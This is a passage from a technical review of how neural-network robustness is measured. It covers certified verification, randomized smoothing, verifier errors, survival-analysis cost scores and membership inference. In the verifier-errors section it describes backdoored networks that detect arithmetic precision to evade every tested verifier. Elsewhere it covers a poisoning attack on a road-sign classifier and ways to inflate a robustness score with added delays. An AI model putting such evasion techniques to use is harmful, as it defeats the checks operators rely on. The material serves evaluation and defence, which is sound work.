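- One random draw is enough to test a defence that uses randomness. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step to attack such defences, and the robust accuracy of one fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. *Auto-ART* proposes at least 50 draws.
- The default settings of TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, give stable robustness. *Auto-ART* cites work showing that some settings mask gradients instead.
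- The model files on a leaderboard match the published code. If they don't, every comparison that uses them inherits the error.

A further assumption is that a quick substitute for attacks works on all kinds of model. *Auto-ART* uses one called the Robustness Diagnostic Index, which compares how far apart the classes are in a network's last internal layer with how spread out each class is:

$$RDI = \frac{d_{inter} - d_{intra}}{d_{inter}}$$

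with negative values set to zero. It takes about 12 seconds per model, against 360 for AutoAttack, and put 42 of the 45 pairs among the ten models in the same order. But *Auto-ART* chose its thresholds using those same ten models, and *Auto-ART* itself warns that the index may not carry over to vision transformers or language models. It is best treated as a way to decide which models to attack first.

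*Auto-ART* also combines its results into a single Security Score, which weights clean accuracy at 40%, the average failure rate of the attacks at 40% and certified robustness at 20%. The score repeats the error of treating an average as a worst case. Suppose one model has a clean accuracy of 95%, and four attacks never succeed against it while a fifth always does. A second model has a clean accuracy of 90%, and all five attacks succeed on the same 30% of inputs. If neither model has any certified robustness, the first scores 0.70 and the second 0.64, even though an attacker who chooses the fifth attack can defeat the first model every time.

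## Certified robustness and how far it can be trusted

Formal verification can prove that no change to the input within the budget alters the model's answer; a failed attack cannot show this. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it applies only to one trained model, one input and one set of allowed changes.

### The property to be proved

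Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, define a classifier f as locally robust at an input x if, for every x′,

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max f(x') = \arg\max f(x)$$

where argmax picks the class with the highest score. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, use a stricter version in which the answer must also match the correct label.

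Verification means finding the smallest margin between the required class and its closest rival anywhere within the budget. If that margin is above zero, no allowed change alters the answer. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. Most verifiers therefore start with a lower bound on the margin. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the true margin may still be positive.

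*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it can prove every true property.

### Bound propagation through one neuron

Suppose a model has one input x, which an attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1, and one hidden ReLU neuron h. The model also passes x directly to the output:

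$$h = \max(0, 2x), \qquad \text{margin} = 0.5 - x + h$$

Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, carries a range of values through each step. Here 2x lies between −2 and 2, so h lies between 0 and 2. The lowest margin these ranges allow is 0.5 − 1 + 0 = −0.5, so the proof fails even though the true margin never falls below 0.5. The bound is too low because it combines x = 1 with h = 0, although x = 1 always gives h = 2.

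Linear bound propagation keeps track of this connection by replacing the neuron with a straight line that never rises above it. Any line h ≥ 2αx with α between 0 and 1 will do, which gives

$$\text{margin} \ge 0.5 + (2\alpha - 1)x$$

With α = 0 or α = 1, the lowest value is again −0.5. With α = 0.5, x cancels out, the bound is 0.5 and the proof succeeds. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to find good slopes for a whole network, as its developers explain in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

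### Branch-and-bound

In larger networks, even the best slopes may not give a positive bound. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases, one where a neuron's input is negative and one where it is positive. In the example, h is zero when x is negative, so the margin is 0.5 − x. When x is positive, h is 2x and the margin is 0.5 + x. Neither case needs an approximation, and the margin is at least 0.5 in both.

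Splitting every neuron would take far too long, since 50 neurons give about 10¹⁵ combinations. Branch-and-bound splits only where it has to:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for all allowed inputs.
2. If the bound is positive, stop, because the property is proved.
3. Otherwise, choose a neuron that could be on or off and split the problem in two.
4. Compute a new bound for each part, using the neuron's state as an extra constraint, and discard any part with a positive bound.
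5. Keep splitting what remains until nothing is left, an input turns up that really changes the answer, or time runs out.

The "β" in α,β-CROWN refers to how it includes the constraints in step 4. The program handles many parts at once on a graphics card. For small networks, it can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer optimiser.

### Certified accuracy and timeouts

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model is proved to classify correctly under every perturbation within the budget. A timeout counts as a failure even though the input may be robust, so the score depends on the time limit.

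Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives the highest robust accuracy each network could have.

| Data and L-infinity budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
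| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide network may be more robust, because the verifier left more of the wide network's images undecided.

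The verifier timed out on few images at 8/255, so the standard network's robust accuracy must be between 35.5% and 36.8%. The leading network on RobustBench is probably more robust, since its accuracy under attack is 73.7% at the same budget, but nobody has proved that it is. With so few timeouts, weak proofs cannot explain this gap, and certified training, which developers used for all six networks, is the more likely cause. It reduces a loss computed from the kind of bounds described above, which makes a network easier to verify but usually less accurate. An operator who insists on proofs at this budget has to accept a model that misclassifies 43% of ordinary images.

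Long time limits for verification may not be worth the extra computation. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the CIFAR-10 networks produced by one training method at 2/255. Cutting the limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced this to 208 hours, and the same networks still ranked highest.

They also found that researchers commonly tune their training settings on the test set, which inflates the scores. Tuning on separate validation images instead worsened the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy for every method. Part of the drop may be because the validation images were taken from the training data, which left a fifth less to train on.

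### The size of network within reach

The verification competition of July 2026 had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks, compared with eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks the previous year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came a close second, with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

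These are some of α,β-CROWN's results:

| Task | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
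| Photograph classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, and the verifier proved all 18 of its properties. But some of these properties allow a change to only one pixel, so the result does not show that VGG-16 is robust at the usual budgets. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, have only two or three layers and are tested at a budget of 1/255, yet 77 of their 200 problems remain unsettled. This is partly because the benchmark excludes the easiest cases, and partly because transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear function than ReLU networks, which makes them harder to verify.

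Much larger networks can be certified if developers design them for it. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build image classifiers with up to 2 billion parameters and a known limit on their slope. Multiplying the limits of a network's layers gives a valid limit for the whole network, but in an ordinary network the result is usually far too high to be useful. LipNeXt uses orthogonal matrices, which change the direction of a signal but not its length, so each layer has a limit of 1 and so does the whole network. The certified radius can then be calculated directly from the margin, without a search.

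On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter version has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an L2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). A version trained for a radius of 1 has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that radius. The best earlier model of this kind had a certified accuracy of 14.2% at the same radius, but it had 51 million parameters, so size probably accounts for part of the gain.

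### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify a classifier of any design without analysing its layers. It builds a new classifier g, which gives the answer that the original classifier f would give most often if the input had random noise added:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\left[f(x + \eta) = c\right], \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee now in standard use. If the leading class has a probability of at least p_A, and p_A is above one half, then no change with an L2 length below

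$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter g's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from solving the linear classifier's flip probability, Φ(−d/σ), for the distance d. With noise of σ = 0.2, the classifier with w = (3, 4) gives the same answer 97.7% of the time. The radius is therefore 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is the input's exact distance to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues showed that the linear case is the worst case, so the radius is valid for any f.

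Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the certificate relies on sampling:

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies and note the most common answer.
2. Classify a larger, fresh batch and count how often that answer appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for its probability, and use this as p_A.
4. If the limit is above one half, report the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

For example, if about 9,930 of 10,000 copies get the same answer, p_A is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee is therefore statistical, unlike a sound branch-and-bound proof. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of relying on a lower bound that is above the true p_A, so a tester who certifies 10,000 images should allow for about ten such errors.

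Certifying a large radius requires many samples. With σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, if all samples agree, 1,000 certify a radius of 1.23 and 100,000 certify only 1.9. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the method's main weakness.

The slow predictions are unavoidable because the certificate covers only g. An operator who certifies g but deploys f to save time has no guarantee, since f may have an adversarial example very close to the input. The noise also reduces accuracy. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several results that point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

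Smoothing was nevertheless the first method to certify ImageNet classifiers. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5. LipNeXt's 41.2% is for a radius less than a third as large, so a deterministic guarantee still means accepting a much smaller radius and lower accuracy. Both radii are small for a photograph. The change that switched the panda's label to gibbon has an L2 length of about 2.7, which exceeds even LipNeXt's larger radius of 1.

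### Variation between training runs

Training a network involves random choices, such as its initial parameters and the order of its training images. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Le and Cao tested how much certified robustness depends on the seed.

Le and Cao trained ten small ResNets, each with four layers, to read handwritten digits from MNIST, and ten more to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Within each group, the networks differed only in their seeds. They used ordinary training, with no defence against attacks, and stopped when test accuracy reached 99.4% for the digits or 84% for the frost images. They ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. They also split the 100 images into halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half did well on the other.

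| Images | L-infinity budget | Average share certified | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.31 |
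| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.46 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.73 |

The standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.057 points for the digits and 0.198 for the frost images. Yet for the digits, the best and worst seeds differed by as much as 83 points in certified robustness, a gap that no one could have detected from accuracy alone.

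The contrast is partly a result of the design. Stopping every network at the same accuracy keeps the accuracies close together, and the digit budgets fall where certified robustness drops by about 30 points for each extra 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001, or roughly 14%, in the budget that a network can withstand. Seeds clearly matter, but their effect is much less alarming when measured this way.

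Le and Cao compared the variation with the gains claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, including LipNeXt. The largest gain in each paper ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. All the gains are smaller than the highest standard deviations, which are 28.9 for the digits and 11.8 for the frost images. For the digits, a chi-square test leaves almost no doubt that the true standard deviation exceeds 9.85. The evidence is weak for the frost images, where the test gives a p-value of 0.171 against the largest gain and 0.046 against the second largest, 8.5 points. Even the second p-value is unconvincing, because 11.8 is the highest of six standard deviations and the other five are all below 6.5.

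The comparison also mixes different kinds of network. Most of the 11 papers propose training methods or designs that make networks provably robust, and these networks might vary less between seeds than ordinary ones. The experiment can't show whether they do, but it does show that a gain of a few points from a single training run is poor evidence that one method is better than another, unless the researchers also report how much their results vary.

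The weak correlations on the Mars images suggest that a seed that does well on one set of images may not do well on another. But each half contains only 50 images, and with only ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.40 to 0.79, so the true correlation could be strong or absent.

Le and Cao argue against choosing the seed with the best certified score, because this amounts to tuning on the test set. The objection doesn't apply if the operator chooses the network on one set of images and measures its certified accuracy on another. Variation between seeds doesn't invalidate existing certificates, because each certificate applies to a particular trained network. But retraining produces a new network, even with the same code and data, so the operator has to verify it again.

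The frost results raise a more practical concern because the average network had certificates for only 39 of the 100 images at the largest budget, 0.0009. That budget is less than a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

### Errors in verifiers

A certificate's reliability depends on the program that produced it. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and Agate gave 955. Agate's developer later found a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

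False proofs are hard to catch because the right answer is usually unknown. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer, none for a timeout and −150 for a wrong answer, but it counts a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, but it came tenth overall and had ten faulty answers on other benchmarks. Its vision transformer result could be a real advance or a set of false proofs. The competition's results cannot show which, because the benchmark's designers had already removed the images that a strong attack could break. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, helps catch false proofs by planting counterexamples that ordinary attacks struggle to find. NeuralSAT had eight faulty answers on it.

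Rounding is a subtler source of error, because verifiers prove properties of the exact mathematical network and the operator runs a rounded version of it. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. The order of operations can also change a result, and parallel hardware may vary the order from one run to the next.

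Jia and Rinard (2020) developed an efficient way to find inputs that contradict a verifier's claims in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports an adversarial example inside the certified radius of an unaltered test image, and proposes computing safer radii with interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors. Szász and colleagues show that this is not enough, because the interval always contains the exact result but may not contain the one the deployed system computes. They built networks with a hidden backdoor that detects the order or precision of the arithmetic and activates only on certain systems, and every verifier they tested missed it.

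For a model built in good faith, rounding should matter only when the margin is almost zero. It is a more serious problem when the model comes from a supplier the operator doesn't trust. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require tools to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them. These checks would catch many bugs in verifiers, but not a backdoor that depends on the operator's hardware.

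### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate for changes of up to 2/255 does not cover a change of 3/255, and it rarely covers a rotation or a patch of fog. Verification can include physical changes if someone describes them mathematically, but the ranges covered are often tiny. One competition benchmark allows an indoor robot's camera to move by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by around 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stays the same for 93 of the benchmark's 100 problems and found counterexamples for six. The benchmark represents the movement as a range of values for each pixel, so some of these counterexamples may be images that no camera would produce.

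Certified accuracy also covers only the test inputs, so a score of 60% does not establish whether a particular new image from the field can be certified. The operator can certify each new image as it arrives, which takes one pass through a model like LipNeXt, thousands of passes with smoothing, and possibly many minutes with branch-and-bound. Such a certificate is useful even if an attacker has already altered the image. If the alteration is smaller than the certified radius, the original image lies within that radius, so the model would have given it the same answer.

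A certified answer can still be wrong. On a test set, correct labels show which certified answers are mistakes, but an image from the field has no label. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) applies the smoothing certificate to adversarial examples to measure how much each one can be changed while the model is certain to keep giving the same wrong answer.

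## The attacker's time and cost as a measure of security

Certificates cover only small changes, and attacks on most ordinary models eventually succeed. An operator may therefore want to know how much time and money an attacker needs. Cryptographers judge ciphers this way. Anyone could break a cipher with a 128-bit key by trying every key, but at a trillion keys per second this would take about 10¹⁹ years. Cryptographers usually call an algorithm broken once someone can attack it in a relatively short time.

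A cipher's designer has a large advantage because each extra bit in the key doubles the attacker's search but barely slows the user. Machine learning has no such setting, and Meyers (2025) argues in the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the attacker often has the advantage. In experiments on support vector machines, a fairly simple kind of classifier, the work needed for an attack grew in proportion to the number of inputs attacked, while the work needed for training grew more steeply with the amount of data.

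### Failure rates and survival times

*A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour et al., 2024) measures attacks with survival analysis, the statistical methods used to study how long patients live and machine parts last. It defines a failure as a misclassification caused by an attack.

The failure rate is the number of misclassifications divided by the total attack time. If an attacker spends 0.01 seconds on each of 100 images and the model misclassifies 75 of them, the failure rate is 75 per second. Meyers defines time to failure as the inverse, total attack time divided by the number of misclassifications, which is about 0.013 seconds in this example.

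These averages hide how the risk changes during an attack. The hazard function gives the rate of failure at time t among inputs that have survived until then:

$$h(t) = \lim_{\Delta t \to 0} \frac{P(t \le T < t + \Delta t \mid T \ge t)}{\Delta t}$$

where T is the time at which the attack succeeds. The survival function is the probability that it has not succeeded before time t:

$$S(t) = P(T \ge t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right)$$

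Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.5 per second. An input that has survived so far has about a 0.5% chance of failing in the next hundredth of a second, and 22% of inputs survive for at least three seconds. The expected survival time, which is the area under the survival function, is two seconds. In a real attack, the hazard would probably fall over time because the easy inputs fail early and leave the hard ones.

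### Accelerated failure time models

An accelerated failure time model estimates how much each feature of a model or attack stretches or shortens the survival time. It assumes that these features change the speed of the clock but not the shape of the curve:

$$S_\theta(t) = S_0\left(\frac{t}{\phi}\right), \qquad \phi = \exp(\theta_1 x_1 + \dots + \theta_p x_p)$$

Here S₀ is the baseline survival function, the x values describe the features, and the θ values are coefficients that the analyst fits to the data.

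If the baseline is the constant hazard of 0.5 and a defence has a coefficient of 0.69, then φ is about 2, so the expected survival time doubles to four seconds and 47% of inputs survive for three seconds. A larger perturbation budget with a coefficient of −1.1 cuts survival times to a third. With both, the expected time is 2 × 2 × ⅓, or about 1.3 seconds.

The analyst also has to choose a shape for the baseline hazard. It is constant in the exponential model, can rise or fall steadily in the Weibull model, and can rise and then fall in the log-logistic model.

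### The Training Rate and Survival Heuristic

The Training Rate and Survival Heuristic, or TRASH score, compares the developer's time with the attacker's:

$$\bar{C}_{adv} = \frac{t_{train}}{E[T \mid 0 < \epsilon \le \epsilon^*]}$$

The score is the training time per sample divided by the expected time to a successful attack within the perturbation budget ε*. If the attacker and defender rent similar hardware, this is also a ratio of their costs. Meyers and colleagues treat any model with a score above 1 as broken and recommend discarding it.

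For example, training for an hour on 50,000 samples takes 3,600/50,000 = 0.072 seconds per sample. If an attack takes 0.01 seconds per image and always succeeds, the score is 0.072/0.01 = 7.2. If it succeeds on only 75 of every 100 images, the average time per success rises to about 0.013 seconds and the score falls to 5.4.

### The ResNet experiments

Meyers and colleagues tested ResNets with 18 to 152 layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes). They varied the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the training data), and shuffled each data set ten times. They attacked 100 images for each combination, running tens of thousands of experiments.

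Four defences that need little computation were tested: adding noise to half the training images, adding noise to the model's output, withholding a prediction when confidence is low, and reducing the number of bits per pixel. The six attacks included the one-step gradient attack, PGD with ten steps, and HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's predictions. None of the defences consistently improved on the undefended networks. Even in the best case, most attacks worked on roughly 75% of images.

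The table shows how well some of the survival models fitted the CIFAR-10 results. Concordance measures how well a model predicts which cases fail sooner; a score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed failure probabilities on data not used to fit the model.

| Survival model | Concordance | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
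| Weibull | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Log-logistic | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Log-normal | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Exponential | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Generalised gamma | 0.52 | 0.17 |

Meyers and colleagues chose the Weibull model, which is reasonable given these figures, but some of the fits look faulty. The generalised gamma model includes the Weibull as a special case, so it should fit at least as well, yet its concordance is close to chance. The exponential is a special case of the Weibull, but it has a much better score on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. With the same data and features, the Weibull's score could be at most 2 points worse, but the reported gap is 11,200.

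A survival model can also achieve a high concordance without capturing much about robustness. An iterative attack runs the network many times, so its duration depends heavily on how long each run takes. The type of attack and the speed of the network can therefore be enough to predict attack times well.

Deeper networks survived longer, but in the survival model, slower inference accounted for most of the gain and the number of layers for little of it. Training time rose faster with depth than survival time did, so the smallest network, ResNet-18, tended to have the best score. More epochs and higher ordinary accuracy were both associated with shorter survival.

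Every configuration did badly against the one-step attack and PGD, and Meyers and colleagues call ResNet "hopelessly insecure". The experiments support this claim for ordinary ResNets with these four defences. Meyers and colleagues excluded adversarial training because it takes too long, although most of the leading models on RobustBench use it.

### Hardware and price

In *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) extended the method to money and electricity. They rented three kinds of graphics card on a budget of $1,000 and ran 1,000 trials for each combination of card and data set, using only the one-step attack.

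| Graphics card | Price per hour | Power | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | $2.55 | 250 W | 900 GB/s |
| P100 | $1.60 | 250 W | 732 GB/s |
| L4 | $0.81 | 72 W | 300 GB/s |

Survival times were about 20% longer on the L4 than on the V100. Meyers and colleagues put the L4's cost saving at 75%, although the listed prices give 68%. They conclude that the L4 is better for both cost and robustness, and suggest that the other cards' extra numerical precision only adds noise when the images have 8 bits per channel.

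The cost saving is real, but the evidence for better robustness is weak. The attack cut accuracy to about the level of random guessing on all three cards, so the L4 models failed just as often, only slightly later. Meyers and colleagues also used a defence that reduces bit depth in their L4 experiments, so the effect of the card is hard to isolate. An attacker with a copy of the model can also run it on any card, not just the type the operator uses.

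Inference time predicted survival about as strongly as perturbation size did, while training time and the number of epochs had no noticeable effect. This agrees with the ResNet result on speed but not with the finding that more epochs shorten survival.

The hardware study also divides training time by the number of epochs as well as the number of samples, which changes the score. If the hour of training in the earlier example consisted of 50 epochs, the time per sample falls from 0.072 to 0.00144 seconds and the score falls from 7.2 to 0.14, which changes the network's classification from broken to acceptable.

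### How the score can mislead

An operator can improve the score without making the model harder to fool. Suppose the 0.01-second attack runs the model ten times, at one millisecond per run. Adding a nine-millisecond pause to every answer lengthens the attack to 0.1 seconds and cuts the score from 7.2 to 0.72, which is low enough to pass. The pause doesn't change the decision boundary, and an attacker with a copy of the model can remove the pause.

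Some delays are harder to remove. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) presents a defence that aims to slow adaptive attacks. It processes each input in 100 steps, so legitimate users have to wait too. An attacker cannot skip steps that change what the classifier receives, but may be able to approximate their gradient with little computation, as attackers do to defeat a rounding step.

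Faster training also improves the score, because it lowers the developer's costs without making the attacker's job any harder. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) reports a method that cuts the time for adversarial training of a large CIFAR-10 network by 46.9%, with similar or better robust accuracy. If the attack time stays the same, a score of 7.2 becomes 3.8.

The reverse problem, in which a defence that works can worsen the score, is more serious. Adversarial training with ten-step PGD needs about 11 gradient calculations for each ordinary one, so training time per sample rises from 0.072 to about 0.79 seconds. If the 0.01-second attack then succeeds on only half the images, the time per success doubles to 0.02 seconds and the score rises from 7.2 to about 40. The more secure model therefore looks more than five times worse.

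The threshold of 1 has little to do with the resources available to an attacker. A model with a score of 0.5 passes, even though the attack in this example takes only 0.14 seconds. Cryptographers would not call a cipher secure because breaking it took twice as long as some step in its design. It would be more relevant to compare the attacker's cost with the attacker's budget or expected gain.

Comparing costs per sample also hides an imbalance, because the developer has to pay for the whole training run, whereas an attacker may need only one success. In the example, training takes an hour, which is 360,000 times as long as one attack. At the V100's price, the training costs $2.55 and a dollar buys about 140,000 attacks. Meyers and colleagues recognise this problem, but it leaves their conclusion unclear. The version of the ResNet paper in Meyers's thesis states both that every configuration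 met the minimum requirement and that all of them failed it.

The expected survival time also depends on when the test stops. Meyers and colleagues measure the area under the survival function only up to the longest time observed, because later outcomes are unknown. If a tester runs only a 0.01-second attack and it never succeeds, the area is 0.01 and the score is again 7.2, so a model that resisted every attack counts as broken.

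Meyers and colleagues argue that survival analysis could replace the enormous test sets that safety standards would otherwise require, because its precision comes from accurate timing. But measuring more accurately how long attacks on 100 images take doesn't show how often the model fails on ordinary inputs. The hardware study's survival models also predict failure probabilities with an average error of about 1%, which is 10,000 times larger than a failure rate of one in a million.

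The ratio is still useful as a quick check during development. Teams already record most of the times it needs, so they can compare two versions of a model with little extra work, provided that the hardware, the attack and the definition of training time stay the same. They should report both times along with the ratio, so readers can see which one changed. The survival model may be more valuable than the ratio, because including inference time as a feature can show when an apparent gain in robustness comes only from slower inference.

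### Measuring effort with several numbers

Schröder and Breier (2024) propose a Risk Measurement Framework (RMF) that reports the damage from an attack separately from the attacker's effort. They based it on an international standard for measuring information security and tried it on a small network that reads German road signs, the kind of component an autonomous vehicle might use. A backdoor attack that poisoned half of the training images reduced accuracy on the poisoned data from 94% to 6%.

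The framework gives four results:

- The damage was 4.62.
- The attack took 21 steps, such as choosing a backdoor or training a substitute classifier.
- The attack and the training together took 1,037 seconds, or about 17 minutes.
- The computer used 9% of its processor and about 8.1 GB of graphics memory.

Schröder and Breier rate the risk as critical. They found no sound way to combine steps, seconds and gigabytes into one measure of effort. Any formula would have to weight them against each other, for example by setting how many seconds one step is worth, and the right weights differ between attackers. An attacker with a powerful computer but little expertise would care most about the number of steps.

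The damage score adds up how far accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fall below 1. The total cannot exceed 4, so the reported score of 4.62 must be a mistake. The reported values of 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 give 3.89. The sum also counts much the same failure several times. Accuracy on the poisoned data alone would be easier to interpret.

The effort figures, given in seconds and gigabytes, don't include gaining control of half the training images, which may be the hardest part of the attack. That could be easy if the developer downloads the images from a public website and almost impossible if they come from the carmaker's own cameras, but the figures are the same in both cases.

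For tabular data, the cost can depend on which features the attacker has to change. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) sorts changes into categories such as negligible, low and medium cost, and trains models to raise the cost of evasion. Evading its best model cost 10.6 times as much as evading an ordinary one. The paper defines cost in four ways, and under all four, one of its models did better than a model trained against L-infinity changes. Operators who cannot agree on how to weigh the costs of changing different features can still choose a model that does better under every plausible weighting.

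### Counting queries

A query is one input sent to a model and one answer received. The number of queries an attack needs doesn't depend on hardware speed, so an operator cannot raise it by adding a pause. For attackers with full access, a similar measure is the number of passes through the model, which Scionis and colleagues use to limit their attack ensembles. Ten-step PGD needs the same number of passes on ResNet-18 as on ResNet-152, so the deeper network gains no advantage on this measure from being slower.

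Survival analysis can count queries, or turns in a conversation with a language model, instead of seconds. It also avoids the common error of averaging only the successful attacks. Suppose an attack on model A succeeds on all 100 test images after 1,000 queries each. On model B, it succeeds on ten images after 100 queries each, and the other 90 survive all 5,000 queries that the tester allows. The average successful attack takes 1,000 queries on A and 100 on B, so B looks ten times easier to attack. Counting each surviving image as 5,000 queries gives averages of 1,000 for A and 4,510 for B, which correctly ranks B as harder to attack, although B's average would rise with a higher limit.

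Some services try to detect and block suspicious queries. For an attack with I iterations on m inputs, Meyers's thesis gives the number of queries needed as

$$Q = I\,m\,(1 - E)$$

where E is the detector's error rate. This cannot be right. With ten iterations on 100 inputs, an attack needs 1,000 queries if nothing blocks them. A detector that misses half of them should make the attack harder, but the formula gives 500. If the attacker simply resends blocked queries and each has an independent chance E of getting through, the expected number is Im/E, or 2,000. A perfect detector then makes the attack impossible, whereas the thesis's formula still allows it after 1,000 queries.

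An operator can slow an attack by limiting how many queries each user may send. At 1,000 a day, an attack that needs 5,000 queries takes five days, which gives the operator five days to notice it. An attacker with 50 accounts could finish in under three hours, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain or the operator can link them.

As with other attack-based scores, a better attack may lower the query count. An attacker who uses queries to train a substitute model can then prepare any number of adversarial examples without sending more. An attacker who obtains the model itself needs no queries.

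## Measures of data leakage, model theft and poisoned training

A model that resists every altered input can still be insecure. Someone who can query a hospital's model may work out whose records the hospital used to train it. A competitor may copy a model by collecting its answers, and a supplier of training data may have planted a fault in the model. Robust accuracy and certified accuracy do not measure any of these threats, so each needs its own metric.

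### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained its model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that a patient's record was in the training data reveals that patient's diagnosis.

The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the model's loss on the record is low, because training lowers the loss on the training data. This works poorly because some records are easy for any model, including one that has never seen them. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore judge each record by its own standard. Their Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) works as follows:

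1. Train many "shadow models" on data like the target's, half of them with the record in question and half without it. Most of the experiments used 256.
2. Find the probability p that each shadow model gives to the record's correct label, and convert it to a score, φ = ln(p/(1 − p)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one Gaussian to the scores of the models that trained on the record and another to the rest.
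4. Compute the same score for the target model and compare how likely it is under the two curves:

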